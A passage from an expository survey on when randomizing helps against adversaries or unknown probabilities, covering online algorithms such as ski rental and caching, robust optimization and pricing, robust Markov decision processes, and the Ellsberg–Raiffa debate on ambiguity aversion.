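Yao's proof assumes that the input is independent of the algorithm's random draw, and the minimax theorem makes the same assumption about nature's choice. This is reasonable for weather because, as Lhomme and colleagues remark, buying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains. It is less reasonable for a computer's cache, a small fast memory that holds copies of *K* pages. Whenever a program asks for a page that isn't there, the computer incurs a loss of 1 and must remove another page to make room. Programs can behave differently depending on which pages are in the cache, and Borodin and Pankratov note that the Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploit this information.

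*On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes three adversaries, all of which know the algorithm and its probabilities. (This Ben-David is not the one who proved the ratio theorem with Blais.)

- The oblivious adversary fixes the whole input before the algorithm draws anything, and pays the best cost in hindsight.
- The adaptive online adversary chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's answers to earlier ones. It must also answer each request itself, before it sees the algorithm's answer.
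- The adaptive offline adversary chooses requests in the same way, but pays the best cost in hindsight for the whole sequence.

The ratio of 1.58 holds against the oblivious adversary. If the season instead ends on the evening of the day the skier buys, the random rule can do worse than the fixed rule. With *B* = 2, the random rule buys on day 1 with probability 1/3, paying 2 against a benchmark of 1, and otherwise pays 3 against a benchmark of 2. Its expected cost is 8/3 and the expected benchmark is 5/3, so its ratio is 1.6, compared with the 1.5 that the fixed rule guarantees. As *B* grows, the ratio of the random rule that is best against the oblivious adversary rises to *e*, about 2.72, while the fixed rule's stays below 2.

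No random rule can beat 2 − 1/*B* against either adaptive adversary. Let *D* be the average day on which the rule buys if the season continues. If *D* is at most *B*, the adversary rents every day and ends the season when the skier buys. The skier pays *D* − 1 + *B* on average and the adversary pays *D*, so the ratio is at least 2 − 1/*B*. If *D* is larger than *B*, the adversary buys on the first morning and prolongs the season until the skier buys. It pays *B*, so the ratio is again above 2 − 1/*B*. (A skier who may never buy does worse still in a long enough season.)

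### Why randomizing fails against the strongest adversary

In ski rental, then, a coin is useless against weather that reacts. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the same is true of every online problem with a finite set of possible answers, provided that the adversary is adaptive and offline:

*If some randomized algorithm has competitive ratio c against every adaptive offline adversary, then some deterministic algorithm has competitive ratio c.*

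Their proof treats the problem as a board game in which one player makes requests and the other answers them. A position is the list of requests and answers so far. The requester has won if the cost so far exceeds *c* times the benchmark for those requests. A position is winning if the requester can force a win from it within some fixed number of moves, whatever the answers are.

If the opening position were winning, the requester would have a strategy that forces every deterministic algorithm's cost above *c* times the benchmark. A randomized algorithm is a random draw of a deterministic one, so its expected cost against this strategy would also exceed *c* times the expected benchmark. This contradicts the assumption, so the opening position is not winning.

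If a position is not winning for the requester, every request has an answer that leads to another position that is not winning. Otherwise the requester could make a request for which every answer leads to a winning position, so the original position would also be winning. The deterministic algorithm chooses a safe answer each time, so the requester never wins and the algorithm's cost never exceeds *c* times the benchmark.

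Ski rental with *B* = 2 shows both cases. For *c* = 1.4 the requester wins within three days. Buying on day 1 costs 2, more than 1.4 × 1. Buying on day 2 brings the total to 3, and renting on both days brings it to at least 3 by day 3. Both exceed 1.4 × 2 = 2.8. For *c* = 1.5, buying on day 1 still loses, but renting on day 1 and buying on day 2 is safe, because the total is 3, exactly 1.5 × 2, and the skier never pays again. This is the fixed rule found at the start.

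The proof needs the set of answers to be finite. With infinitely many answers, each might lose within some number of moves while no single number is enough for all of them. The theorem also doesn't provide a practical algorithm, because finding safe answers may be impossible for a computer. Ben-David and colleagues cite a game by Deng and Mahajan in which a computable randomized strategy matches the benchmark, but no computable deterministic strategy achieves any finite ratio.

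By a companion theorem, if an algorithm *G* has ratio *c* against every adaptive online adversary, and some algorithm *H* has ratio *d* against every oblivious one, then *G* has ratio at most *c* × *d* against every adaptive offline adversary. This holds because an online adversary could answer its own requests by running *H* privately, and *G* would then cost at most *c* times as much as *H*. The requests don't depend on *H*'s draws, so *H* costs at most *d* times the benchmark. A deterministic algorithm with ratio *c* × *d* therefore exists.

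In caching, the ratio can differ widely between adversaries. No deterministic rule has a ratio below *K*, the number of pages the cache holds, because the adversary can always request the page that the rule has just removed. Against an oblivious adversary, the best random rule achieves 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*, which is about 2.93 for a cache of ten pages. For the same cache, removing a page at random has ratio 10 against the adaptive online adversary, but the adaptive offline adversary can force about 29.3, which is 10 × 2.93.

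### Limiting the damage in a single run

Even against an oblivious adversary, the ratio of 1.58 is an average over the skier's random draws. Dinitz, Im and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental*, calculate how bad a single run can be. If renting for the whole season costs half as much as buying the skis, the best random rule buys before the season ends with probability (√*e* − 1)/(*e* − 1), about 38%. In those runs, the skier pays more than twice the benchmark, which never happens under the fixed rule. In a very short season, the ratio is on the order of *B* with probability on the order of 1/*B*.

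A cap on the ratio in every run limits how early the skier may buy. Measure time in units of the purchase price again. A skier who buys at time *t*, just before the season ends, pays 1 + *t* instead of *t*. To keep the ratio at or below *γ*, the skier must therefore rent until at least 1/(*γ* − 1). Dinitz and colleagues find the best average ratio under such a cap:

$$1+\frac{\gamma-1}{1+\gamma\left(e^{\,1-1/(\gamma-1)}-1\right)}.$$

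| Cap on the ratio in any run | Earliest purchase, as a share of the price paid in rent | Best average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 1/9 | 1.59 |
| None | 0 | 1.58 |

The skier therefore keeps most of the benefit of randomizing even under a fairly strict cap. With a cap of 3, the skier buys at time ½ with probability 34% and otherwise at a random time between ½ and 1, and the average ratio is only 0.1 above the best possible.

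Rules that limit the probability of a bad run are stranger than rules that exclude one. Suppose the ratio may exceed 2 with probability at most *δ*. If the season ends at time *x*, buying between 2*x* − 1 and *x* pushes the ratio above 2, so the probability of buying in any such window must be at most *δ*. When *δ* is small, the best rule assigns the full probability *δ* to buying early in a window, then stops buying until the next window opens. In an example with 1,000 days, the rule has five separate buying periods when *δ* is 0.19 and six when it is 0.18. *Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental* (Cui and Dinitz, 2025) extends the analysis to a purchase that lowers the rent without ending it.

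In other problems, randomizing can lower the average without making the worst run worse. *Pure Tail Constraints for Online Problems* (Basiak, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2026) studies online bidding, where a bidder submits rising bids until one reaches an unknown target and pays the sum of all of them. Doubling the bid each time keeps the ratio of this sum to the target at or below 4, the best guarantee any deterministic rule can give. If the doubling starts from a suitably random point, the ratio still never exceeds 4, but its average falls to 2.89. Reaching the best possible average, *e* or about 2.72, requires raising the cap only to 4.30.

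They find the same pattern for a searcher on a line who doesn't know the target's distance or direction. The best deterministic ratio is 9. Randomizing lowers the average to 5.33 while keeping 9 as the cap, and the best possible average of 4.59 needs a cap of about 10.95. In ski rental, randomizing can't lower the average without raising the cap, because only one purchase date guarantees a ratio of 2. In line search, doubling guarantees 9 from many starting points, and the targets that are bad for one starting point are not bad for another.

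Basiak and colleagues also consider a problem in which the algorithm learns more as it goes. A computer must acknowledge the data packets it receives. Each acknowledgment costs 1 and covers every waiting packet, but delay also has a cost. They find a random rule with the same trade-off between cap and average as in ski rental, but cannot show that it is optimal. Their lower bound exceeds *e*/(*e* − 1) only when the cap is below about 2.22, and the best trade-off remains unknown.

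## When randomizing is worth something to a worst-case optimizer

Planners who schedule hospital admissions or choose factory sites rarely know every number their plan depends on. In robust optimization, the planner lists the plausible values of the unknown numbers and picks the plan whose worst result over that list is best. If the unknowns are probabilities, the list contains distributions, and the method is called distributionally robust optimization. Both methods apply Wald's rule, and most work on them is limited to finding a single fixed plan. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, asked when a planner can do strictly better by choosing a plan at random than by using any fixed plan. The random draw is independent of everything else that is uncertain, as in the minimax theorem.

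### Known probabilities

Delage and colleagues start with planners who know the probabilities but dislike risk. A risk measure assigns each uncertain payoff a number, with lower numbers for safer payoffs. Delage and colleagues assume this number depends only on the payoff's distribution, so risk from the planner's own randomizing counts the same as any other risk.

Randomizing gains nothing if the set of plans is convex, like the farmer's divisions of a field, and the risk measure is convex too. A risk measure is convex if a blend of plans is never riskier than the weighted average of the risks of its parts. Suppose a planner tosses a fair coin and chooses plan *X* on heads and plan *Y* on tails. Swapping heads and tails gives a second random plan with the same distribution of payoffs, and so the same risk. A planner who held half of each random plan would have half of *X* and half of *Y*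 however the coin landed. By convexity, this blend is no riskier than the random plans, so the planner can choose it instead of tossing the coin.

Indivisible plans need a different condition, which concerns only the risk measure. Delage and colleagues call a measure mixture-quasiconcave if a random draw between two payoffs is never less risky than the safer of the two. Under such a measure, randomizing cannot help, whatever the set of plans. Expected utility meets this condition, and so do the mean with a penalty for variance and most measures that banks use. Under one of these, conditional value-at-risk (the average loss in the worst share of cases), randomizing can even hurt. For example, a certain loss of 1 and a gamble that loses 2 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise both have an average loss of 1 in the worst half of cases. Choosing between them by coin toss raises that average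 to 1.25.

Some other measures do reward randomizing. In an example from Delage and colleagues, a manager must choose one of five projects, each of which has a low or a high result with equal chance. The manager's score is the mean minus the semi-variance, which is the average squared shortfall below the mean. (Amounts are in millions of dollars. The last column applies when the probabilities are uncertain.)

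| Project | Low | High | Mean | Score | Worst-case mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.79 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 3.50 | 1.73 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 5.39 | 2.65 | −1.13 | −0.10 |
| 5 | −0.51 | 6.62 | 3.06 | −3.30 | −0.51 |

Project 2 has the best score of any single project, 0.53. Choosing project 1 with probability 81% and project 4 with probability 19% scores 0.69, although project 4 alone scores worse than the first three. Project 4's low result is 2.75 below that project's own mean but only 1.02 below the random plan's mean of 0.92, and results above the mean carry no penalty.

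Semi-variance penalties can rank one payoff below another that is never better, but this flaw does not fully explain why randomizing helps. In some problems, randomizing also helps under a related measure that uses the square root of the semi-variance with a weight of at most 1, and this measure satisfies all the standard axioms for a sensible risk measure.

### Unknown probabilities

When the probabilities are unknown, a cautious planner scores each plan by its highest risk over all the distributions considered possible. Delage and colleagues call such measures ambiguity averse and show that they follow from two axioms about preferences. Their main theorem is that, for every such measure that meets a mild continuity condition, some problem with indivisible options has a random plan that beats every fixed one. This includes measures that never reward randomizing when the probabilities are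 known, such as expected loss.

The proof uses an urn with balls of *K* colors in unknown proportions. A player names a color and draws a ball, losing 1 if the ball has that color and winning 1 otherwise. For any fixed color, the worst case is an urn containing only that color, so the player is certain to lose 1. A player who names each color with probability 1/*K* loses with probability 1/*K*, whatever the urn contains.

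With two colors, the random plan has an expected payoff of 0 instead of −1. More cautious measures may need more colors before randomizing helps. A player who looks only at the average payoff in the worst 5% of cases gains nothing from randomizing over 20 colors, because the player loses in exactly 5% of cases and that average is still −1. With 40 colors, only half of the worst 5% are losses, and the average rises to 0. Continuity ensures that some number of colors is enough. This condition excludes a planner who looks only at the worst possible payoff, since a loss remains possible however many colors there are.

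The theorem shows that such a problem exists for each measure, not that randomizing helps in every problem. With 40 colors, a player who could spread the stake evenly over all of them would get 0.95 for certain and would have no reason to randomize. More generally, the result for convex measures and convex sets of plans still holds when the probabilities are unknown.

Randomizing can raise the worst-case mean a lot, as the five projects show. Suppose the manager now wants the highest worst-case mean, and nature can shift the odds within a budget. Nature can make the low result certain for any one of projects 3, 4 and 5, or make low results somewhat more likely for several projects at once. The best fixed choice is project 1, with a worst-case mean of 0.50. The paper names project 5, but its formula gives that project −0.51. The best random plan picks projects 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities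 of 47%, 30% and 23%. Its mean is 2.31 at even odds, and nature lowers that by about 0.83 if it spends the whole budget on any one of the three projects. The plan therefore guarantees a mean of 1.48, almost three times what project 1 guarantees.

### Pricing several products

Guan and Mišić (2023), in *Randomized Robust Price Optimization*, study a firm that sets prices for several products together. The firm has estimated how demand responds to prices but does not trust the estimates. It maximizes worst-case revenue over a set of possible demand models and may draw its whole list of prices at random.

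If the problem has a pure saddle point, randomizing doesn't help, because the best fixed price list already guarantees the value of the game. Guan and Mišić turn this into a test for firms that choose from finitely many price lists. The test takes the best fixed list and the demand model that is worst for it. If that list is also optimal under that model, randomizing cannot help. If another list would do better under that model, and no other model is equally bad for the best fixed list, randomizing strictly helps.

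Table B illustrates the second case. The best fixed option is Bottom, its only worst state is Left, and the best reply to Left is Top. Playing Top with a small probability raises the expected payoff in Left. It lowers the expected payoff in Right, but Bottom's payoff is higher there than in Left, so the worst-case expected payoff still rises. In Table A, option *a* is the best reply to state 1, one of its worst states, so randomizing cannot raise the worst-case expected payoff.

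Even when there is no saddle point, randomizing may not help, as in the earlier game with payoff *s*⁴/4 − *s*²/2 + *xs*. If the firm can choose any prices in a convex set and revenue is concave in prices under every demand model, charging the average of a price distribution does at least as well as drawing prices from it. This holds for any collection of demand models.

Guan and Mišić conclude that randomizing is useless only under restrictive conditions. The standard demand models for a single product usually meet them, because revenue rises to one peak and then falls as the price increases. With several products, total revenue is a sum of such curves and can have several peaks. Shops also tend to choose from a short list of prices, such as those ending in 9, so the average of two prices on the list may not be on it.

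The experiments measured the gains on random problems with 5 to 20 products and five possible prices for each. Demand was linear, semi-log (the logarithm of demand is linear in prices) or log-log (the logarithm of demand is linear in the logarithms of prices). Nature could change the estimated parameters as long as the relative errors added up to no more than a budget. A budget of 0.1 lets nature change one parameter by 10%, and a budget of 2 by 200%. The table shows how much the best random plan raised worst-case revenue over the best fixed prices found. Each range covers the four problem sizes, with results averaged over 24 problems per size.

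| Demand model | Budget of 0.1 | Budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0% | 0.8% to 8.5% |
| Semi-log | 5% to 13% | 117% to 8,875% |
| Log-log | 8% to 42% | 20% to 925% |

The largest figures need caution because they come from an extreme budget, in models where small changes in the parameters multiply demand. Guan and Mišić also limited the search for the best fixed prices to 20 minutes, and it often reached that limit in the larger log-log problems. Some of the fixed prices may therefore not be the best ones, which would inflate the measured gain from randomizing, although the authors report that the search usually found good prices early.

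With the same kind of budget, their tests on real data avoid this problem, because each search for the best fixed prices finished in under two minutes. They estimated demand for 11 brands of orange juice from the sales records of a Chicago grocery chain, and allowed five prices for each brand, from the lowest to the highest on record. Randomizing raised worst-case revenue by 18% to 47% in the semi-log model and by 28% to 92% in the log-log model. For the log-log model with a budget of 0.8, the plans compare as follows:

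| Plan | Worst-case revenue | Revenue if the estimates are right |
|---|---|---|
| Best prices for the estimates | 102,893 | 1,112,051 |
| Best fixed prices for the worst case | 162,277 | 782,894 |
| Best random prices for the worst case | 260,050 | 672,482 |

Here the random plan gains 60% in the worst case and loses 14% if the estimates are right. It draws from only six price lists, each of which sets every brand at its lowest or highest price.

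Guan and Mišić also tested the prices on data they did not use for estimation. In both the semi-log and log-log models, random prices earned more than prices based on the estimates alone. Random prices also earned more than the fixed robust prices in the semi-log model, and about as much in the log-log model.

### Decisions over time

Other planners act repeatedly, and each action affects the situation they face next. A Markov decision process models such a problem with a set of situations, a set of actions, a reward for each step and transition probabilities, which are the chances of reaching each next situation after each action. (Situations are usually called states, but here that word refers to nature's choices.) A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If the planner knows the transition probabilities, some policy that always takes the same action in the same situation is optimal.

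In a robust Markov decision process, the planner knows only a set that contains the transition probabilities, and nature picks the worst ones. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, surveys the field. Whether the planner should randomize depends on how nature's choices for different actions are linked, and there are two standard assumptions:

- Under sa-rectangularity, nature chooses the transition probabilities separately for each action in each situation.
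- Under s-rectangularity, nature chooses separately for each situation, but its choices for different actions in the same situation may be linked.

A version of Grand-Clément's example shows the difference. A traveler at a crossroads repeatedly takes one of two roads, reaches either a good place with reward 1 or a bad place with reward 0, and returns to the crossroads. Road 1 leads to the good place with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8, and road 2 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7.

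Suppose first that nature chooses the two probabilities separately. It sets them to 0.3 and 0.2, whatever the traveler does. The traveler should always take road 1, which guarantees 0.3 per trip, because mixing in road 2 only lowers the average. In general, when nature chooses separately for each action, the worst case for a mixture of actions is the weighted average of their separate worst cases, which never exceeds the largest of them.

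Now suppose the roads are linked, so that when road 1 has probability *p*, road 2 has probability 1 − *p*. The ranges are the same as before, but nature can no longer make both roads bad at once. A traveler who always takes road 1 still guarantees only 0.3. One who chooses a road by tossing a fair coin on every trip reaches the good place with probability *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)/2 = 0.5, whatever *p* is. If nature chooses *p* = 0.5, every policy reaches the good place with probability 0.5, so no policy guarantees more.

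When the choices are separate, nature can do as much damage as an adversary that sees which action the planner has drawn. Randomizing then doesn't help, for the same reason as in online problems. Grand-Clément relates this case to two-player games with perfect information, and the linked case to games where both sides move at once. The right assumption depends on the source of the uncertainty. If one unknown fact, such as which valley has flooded, affects both roads, treating them separately makes the guarantee too pessimistic and hides the benefit of randomizing.

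Remembering earlier trips can matter more than randomizing. In Grand-Clément's original example, *p* is either 0 or 1 and never changes, so a single trip reveals which road is good. Suppose rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. Tossing a coin on every trip guarantees a total of 2.37. Taking road 1 first and the good road from then on guarantees 3.84, and choosing the first road by a coin toss raises this to 4.29. If *p* could also be 0.5, the first trip would reveal nothing useful in that case, and the guarantee would fall back to 2.37.

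### A stopping problem where only nature mixes

In some games, only nature has a reason to randomize. *Exact Finite-Horizon Difference Prophet Inequalities for Randomized Single-Threshold Rules* (Kleiner, 2026) solves one such stopping problem. A seller receives a fixed number of independent offers between 0 and 1, all from the same known distribution. The seller accepts the first offer above a threshold, or the last offer if no earlier offer qualifies. The seller's loss is the expected best offer minus the expected accepted offer, and nature picks the distribution that maximizes this loss.

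With two offers, the seller should accept the first if it falls in the top half of the distribution. For any level *t*, let *y* be the probability that an offer is at most *t*. The better of the two offers exceeds *t* with probability 1 − *y*². If *y* is below ½, the accepted offer exceeds *t* with probability 1 − *y*/2, so the difference is *y*(½ − *y*). If *y* is ½ or more, the difference is (1 − *y*)(*y* − ½). These differences peak at 1/16, when *y* is ¼ or ¾. The expected loss is the average difference over all levels from 0 to 1, so it is at most 1/16 for every distribution.

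Nature's pure strategies in this game are single values of *y*, and none of them hurts the seller on its own. For example, if *y* is ¼ at every level, every offer is either 0 or 1, and a seller who accepts only 1s loses nothing. Nature must give equal weight to ¼ and ¾, which corresponds to offers of 0, ½ and 1 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. The better offer is then worth 11/16 on average, but no rule earns more than 10/16 on average.

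The seller gains nothing by drawing the threshold at random because the loss is convex in the seller's choice. For each *y*, the loss is the larger of two linear functions of the probability of rejecting the first offer. Using the average of several such probabilities therefore does at least as well as drawing one of them at random. Kleiner proves the same for any number of offers, measuring the seller's choice by the probability of reaching the last offer. The worst-case loss rises with the number of offers, from 0.0625 for two toward a limit of about 0.174.

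In the game with two offers, pure strategies leave a gap of 1/16, which closes completely when nature mixes. The seller still randomizes when an offer exactly equals the threshold, accepting it with a fixed probability.

### What randomizing costs

A mixed strategy can be too large to write down. Wilder (2017), in *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure*, considers a defender who places checkpoints on a road network while an attacker chooses a route. Five checkpoints on 100 roads allow about 75 million placements, and a mixed strategy may give a probability to each. Instead of listing them, Wilder's algorithm computes how often each road should have a checkpoint, then draws a valid placement whenever the defender has to act. It guarantees at least (1 − 1/*e*)², or about 40%, of the best possible value, minus a small error.

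But finding a good fixed plan can be harder still. Wilder cites a proof that, for problems of this kind, no efficient algorithm can come close to the best fixed choice unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Guan and Mišić found a similar contrast in practice: in their log-log problems with 20 products and the largest budget, computing the best random prices took about 45 seconds on average, while the search for the best fixed prices reached the 20-minute limit.

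A more serious difficulty arises when the planner decides only once. The manager whose random plan scored 0.69 might draw project 4, which scores −1.13 alone, or project 1, which scores 0.52. Project 2 looks better than either, so the manager has a reason to ignore the draw. The same happens when the odds are uncertain. A manager who draws project 5 faces a worst-case mean of −0.51 and could get 0.50 by switching to project 1. Delage and colleagues suggest committing in advance, for example by handing the choice to a third party, signing a contract with a penalty for deviating, or announcing the plan publicly. They do not argue against planners who reject any criterion that leads to this inconsistency. Their analysis also assumes that a fair coin is as good as an urn with known, equal proportions, which not everyone accepts.

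The difficulty is smaller when the planner acts many times and cares about the total. Wilder notes that randomizing suits such cases. Guan and Mišić, like Eren and Maglaras, use each option in proportion to its probability instead of drawing one at random. If a plan gives three price lists probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a chain with 50 sales regions can use them in 10, 15 and 25 regions. The total then no longer depends on a single draw, provided the regions respond to prices in the same way.

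Randomizing can also be hard to justify to the people it affects. Grand-Clément gives the example of choosing medical treatments at random, which leaves part of the decision to a random number generator. It is unclear how to explain that to practitioners. Guan and Mišić note that random pricing could be unfair because some customers would see better prices than others. They suggest that customers might find a plan with fewer price lists fairer, and prove that the firm never needs more lists than the number of uncertain parameters plus one. With 11 products that limit is 133, far above the six lists in the orange juice example.

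## Does a coin toss remove ambiguity? Raiffa's argument and the replies

Every gain from randomizing described so far depends on treating a coin toss as real protection against unknown probabilities. Since 1961, decision theorists have disagreed about whether a person who dislikes unknown odds has good reason to value the toss. They agree about the arithmetic, and most of the debate concerns one example with colored balls.

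### Ellsberg's two urns

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes two urns, each containing 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn I may have any number of red balls from 0 to 100, while Urn II has exactly 50 of each color. A player bets on a color, draws a ball from one of the urns and wins $100 if the color matches. Judging from informal answers, Ellsberg expected most people not to care which color they bet on within either urn, but to prefer Urn II to Urn I for a bet on either color.

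No probabilities fit this pattern. Preferring red from Urn II suggests that the player gives red a chance below ½ in Urn I, and preferring black from Urn II suggests the same for black, but the two chances must add up to 1. The pattern therefore violates the axioms Savage used to justify acting on personal probabilities. Economists call the preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

In the terms of a worst-case game, nature chooses the mix in Urn I, and the payoff is the player's chance of winning.

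| Bet on Urn I | No red balls | 50 red balls | 100 red balls | Worst chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Black | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin picks the color | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A bet on either color has a worst-case winning probability of 0, so the pure maxmin value is 0. If nature moves first, its best choice is 50 red balls, which limits the player's chance of winning to ½. The gap is therefore ½. Choosing the color by a fair coin toss closes it, because the player then wins with probability ½*θ* + ½(1 − *θ*) = ½ whatever the share *θ* of red balls.

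Nature has no need to mix. Choosing between an all-red urn and an all-black one by a fair coin gives the player the same chances as a single urn with 50 of each. The possible shares of red already form a convex set, except that balls come whole. (With 99 balls, nature would have to toss a coin between 49 and 50 red ones to hold the player to exactly ½.)

A player may know more than nothing about the urn. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for such cases, now called maxmin expected utility. The player has a set *C* of probability distributions, called priors, that seem possible, and scores each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. As Lu (2021), in *Random ambiguity*, states it, the value of an option *f* is

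$$\min_{\pi\in C}\;\sum_s \pi(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

Taking the set of priors *C* to be convex doesn't change any act's minimum expected utility, because the expected utility under a blend of two priors lies between the expected utilities under each. The rule is Wald's if *C* contains every distribution and ordinary expected utility if it contains only one. For a player who thinks the share of red balls lies between 0.3 and 0.7, a bet on either color is worth 0.3, and tossing a fair coin to choose the color is worth 0.5.

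### Raiffa's argument

Howard Raiffa replied in 1961 that the player can make the unknown urn (Urn I) as good as the known one (Urn II) by tossing a fair coin and betting on red from Urn I after heads and on black after tails. Whichever color is drawn, the player has a ½ chance of having bet on it. Urn II offers the same chance, so there is no reason to pay extra for it. Ellsberg reports that Raiffa thought people who did so might "need more drill" in the axioms.

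The argument has four premises.

- The coin is independent of the urn. If heads always went with black balls and tails with red ones, the player would lose every time.
- The urn does not respond to the toss. If someone could fill it after seeing the coin land, they could leave out the player's color.
- The player judges the gamble by averaging over the coin within each possible mix, and looks for the worst mix only afterward.
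- The player will abide by the coin.

The minimax theorem also assumes independence and a nature that cannot react to the draw.

Raiffa's argument is compatible with maxmin expected utility. A player who follows that rule and accepts the premises values the coin at ½, the same as Urn II. The argument only rules out paying extra for known odds when the coin is available. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, cite a general result that relies on a theorem of Wald's. If a player can randomize and stick to the outcome, expected utility can explain any of their choices that ambiguity aversion can explain.

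By the minimax theorem, the best mixture is also a best reply to the least favourable distribution, so the player acts like someone who believes in that distribution. For Ellsberg's urn, the belief is that half the balls are red, but it changes with the prizes. If black paid twice as much as red, the best mixture would bet on red with probability 2/3, which fits a belief that two thirds of the balls are red. Someone who maximizes expected utility would hold the same belief about the urn in both problems. Ambiguity aversion can therefore still appear when we compare problems, even if the player always uses the coin.

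Raiffa also assumes that the player may choose the color. Ellsberg's comparisons between the two urns set red against red and black against black, so the player couldn't randomize between colors. Ellsberg noted in a footnote that people who could choose both the color and the urn could toss a coin for the color, and that this might affect their choices. Raiffa's argument therefore doesn't show that a preference for Urn II in the original comparisons was mistaken, but it does apply to the many later experiments that let people pick a color.

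Independence is easy to accept for a real coin, and decision theorists usually build it into their models. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) write in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty* that the classic framework of Anscombe and Aumann (1963) assumes that the randomizing device is independent and that the urn's uncertainty resolves before the device does. A coin toss imagined in one's head is less reliable. If it comes up heads with probability 0.6, the guaranteed chance of winning falls to 0.4, which is still better than a bet on one color but worse than a bet on Urn II.

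### Averaging over the coin first or last

The objection that has produced the most theory concerns the order of averaging. Once the coin has landed, the player holds a bet on red or a bet on black, and either one is as ambiguous as before. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, contrasts two ways to evaluate the toss. A player who thinks nothing about the urn can be excluded gets

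$$\min_\theta\left[\tfrac12\theta+\tfrac12(1-\theta)\right]=\tfrac12 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \tfrac12\min_\theta\theta+\tfrac12\min_\theta(1-\theta)=0.$$

The calculation on the left averages over heads and tails for each mix and then takes the worst mix, as Raiffa does. The calculation on the right finds the worst case after heads and the worst case after tails, and then averages the two. Saito regards both as legitimate and leaves the choice to the player.

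He values the coin at *δ* times the left-hand result plus (1 − *δ*) times the right-hand one, where *δ* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the player believes that randomizing removes the effects of uncertainty. Under total ignorance the coin is worth *δ*/2. If the share of red lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and *δ* is ½, it is worth ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.4. The player would then accept a chance of winning up to 0.1 lower to bet on Urn II instead, compared with 0.2 if someone else had fixed the color.

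In general, when the player has no favorite color, the premium for Urn II is (1 − *δ*)/2 times the width of the range of possible shares, so the premium alone does not determine both *δ* and the width. A player with *δ* = 0 and a range from 0.4 to 0.6 also has a premium of 0.1.

Saito separates them by comparing three values: one bet by itself, the freedom to choose between the two bets, and the best mixture of the two with the coin resolved last. The method doesn't require watching anyone toss a coin, since people may randomize in their heads. In the example the values are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Freedom of choice adds 0.1, half of the 0.2 that the late coin would add, so *δ* is ½. A player with *δ* = 0 gains nothing from having both colors to choose from.

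Saito's calculation on the right assumes that the urn has no red balls after heads and no black balls after tails. No single urn fits both assumptions, and if the urn was filled before the toss, betting by the coin wins half the time whatever the urn contains. For such an urn, the calculation is hard to defend as a judgment about the chance of winning, but easier to defend as a prediction of how the player will feel about the bet after the toss.

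Saito's earlier paper, *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (2011), distinguishes randomizing before the state resolves from randomizing after it. It allows *δ* to be negative, so a player can dislike an early toss. Saito applies this to an experiment by Dominiak and Schnedler. Of the 35 participants who valued randomizing after the draw, 6 also liked randomizing before it, 17 were indifferent and 12 disliked it. Of the 14 who were indifferent to randomizing after the draw, 12 were also indifferent to randomizing before it. Saito concludes that attitudes toward the two kinds of toss differ. Kuzmics and colleagues group the same experiment with two others and conclude that participants did not care about timing. With only 35 people in the crucial group, the experiment does little to settle the disagreement.

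People can dislike an early toss without being pessimistic about the urn, because the toss may give them more to think about. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, give the example of bets on whether it will be at least 20°C in Athens or in Beijing. A person who bets on Athens has to think about one unfamiliar city, while a person who tosses a coin between the bets has to think about two. In their model, the person chooses how much mental effort to put into narrowing the set of priors.

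Suppose each bet is worth 30 at first, and thinking hard about a city costs 10 and raises the value of the bet on it to 50. A bet on Athens alone is then worth 50 − 10 = 40. The coin toss is worth only 30, whether the person thinks about neither city, about one (½ × 50 + ½ × 30 − 10) or about both (50 − 20). This reason for preferring a single bet to the toss applies less to Ellsberg's urn, where thinking about the one urn can help with both colors.

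### An urn that can still change

Other replies deny that nature has finished choosing when the coin lands. In the model of Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, nature moves twice. Before the player moves, it picks a scenario, which is a set of priors. After the player moves, it picks one prior from that set. The value of a random choice that selects each option *f* with probability *P*(*f*) is

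$$\min_{M}\;\sum_f P(f)\,\min_{\pi\in M}\;\sum_s \pi(s)\,u(f(s)),$$

where *M* ranges over the scenarios. The player can hedge against the outer minimum, which nature fixes before the toss, but not against the inner one, which nature settles afterward.

For example, suppose there are two scenarios for the urn. The share of red balls lies between 0.2 and 0.6 in one, and between 0.4 and 0.8 in the other. A bet on either color alone is worth 0.2. If a coin picks red on heads and the other color on tails, the worst share of red in the first scenario is 0.2 after heads and 0.6 after tails, so the bet is worth ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.3. The second scenario also gives 0.3. Randomizing therefore raises the guarantee from 0.2 to 0.3, still below the 0.5 in Raiffa's argument. The guarantee would be 0.5 if each scenario contained a single share of red. If there were one scenario from 0.2 to 0.8, the coin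 would add nothing, as when an online adversary sees the draw.

This reply is convincing for a bet on next year's share prices, which depend partly on events that have not yet happened and might conceivably respond to what the investor does. It is weak for a sealed urn, where only the draw is unsettled and the toss does not influence it. Here the inner minimum expresses the player's distrust rather than a fact about the order of events.

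### Sticking to the result

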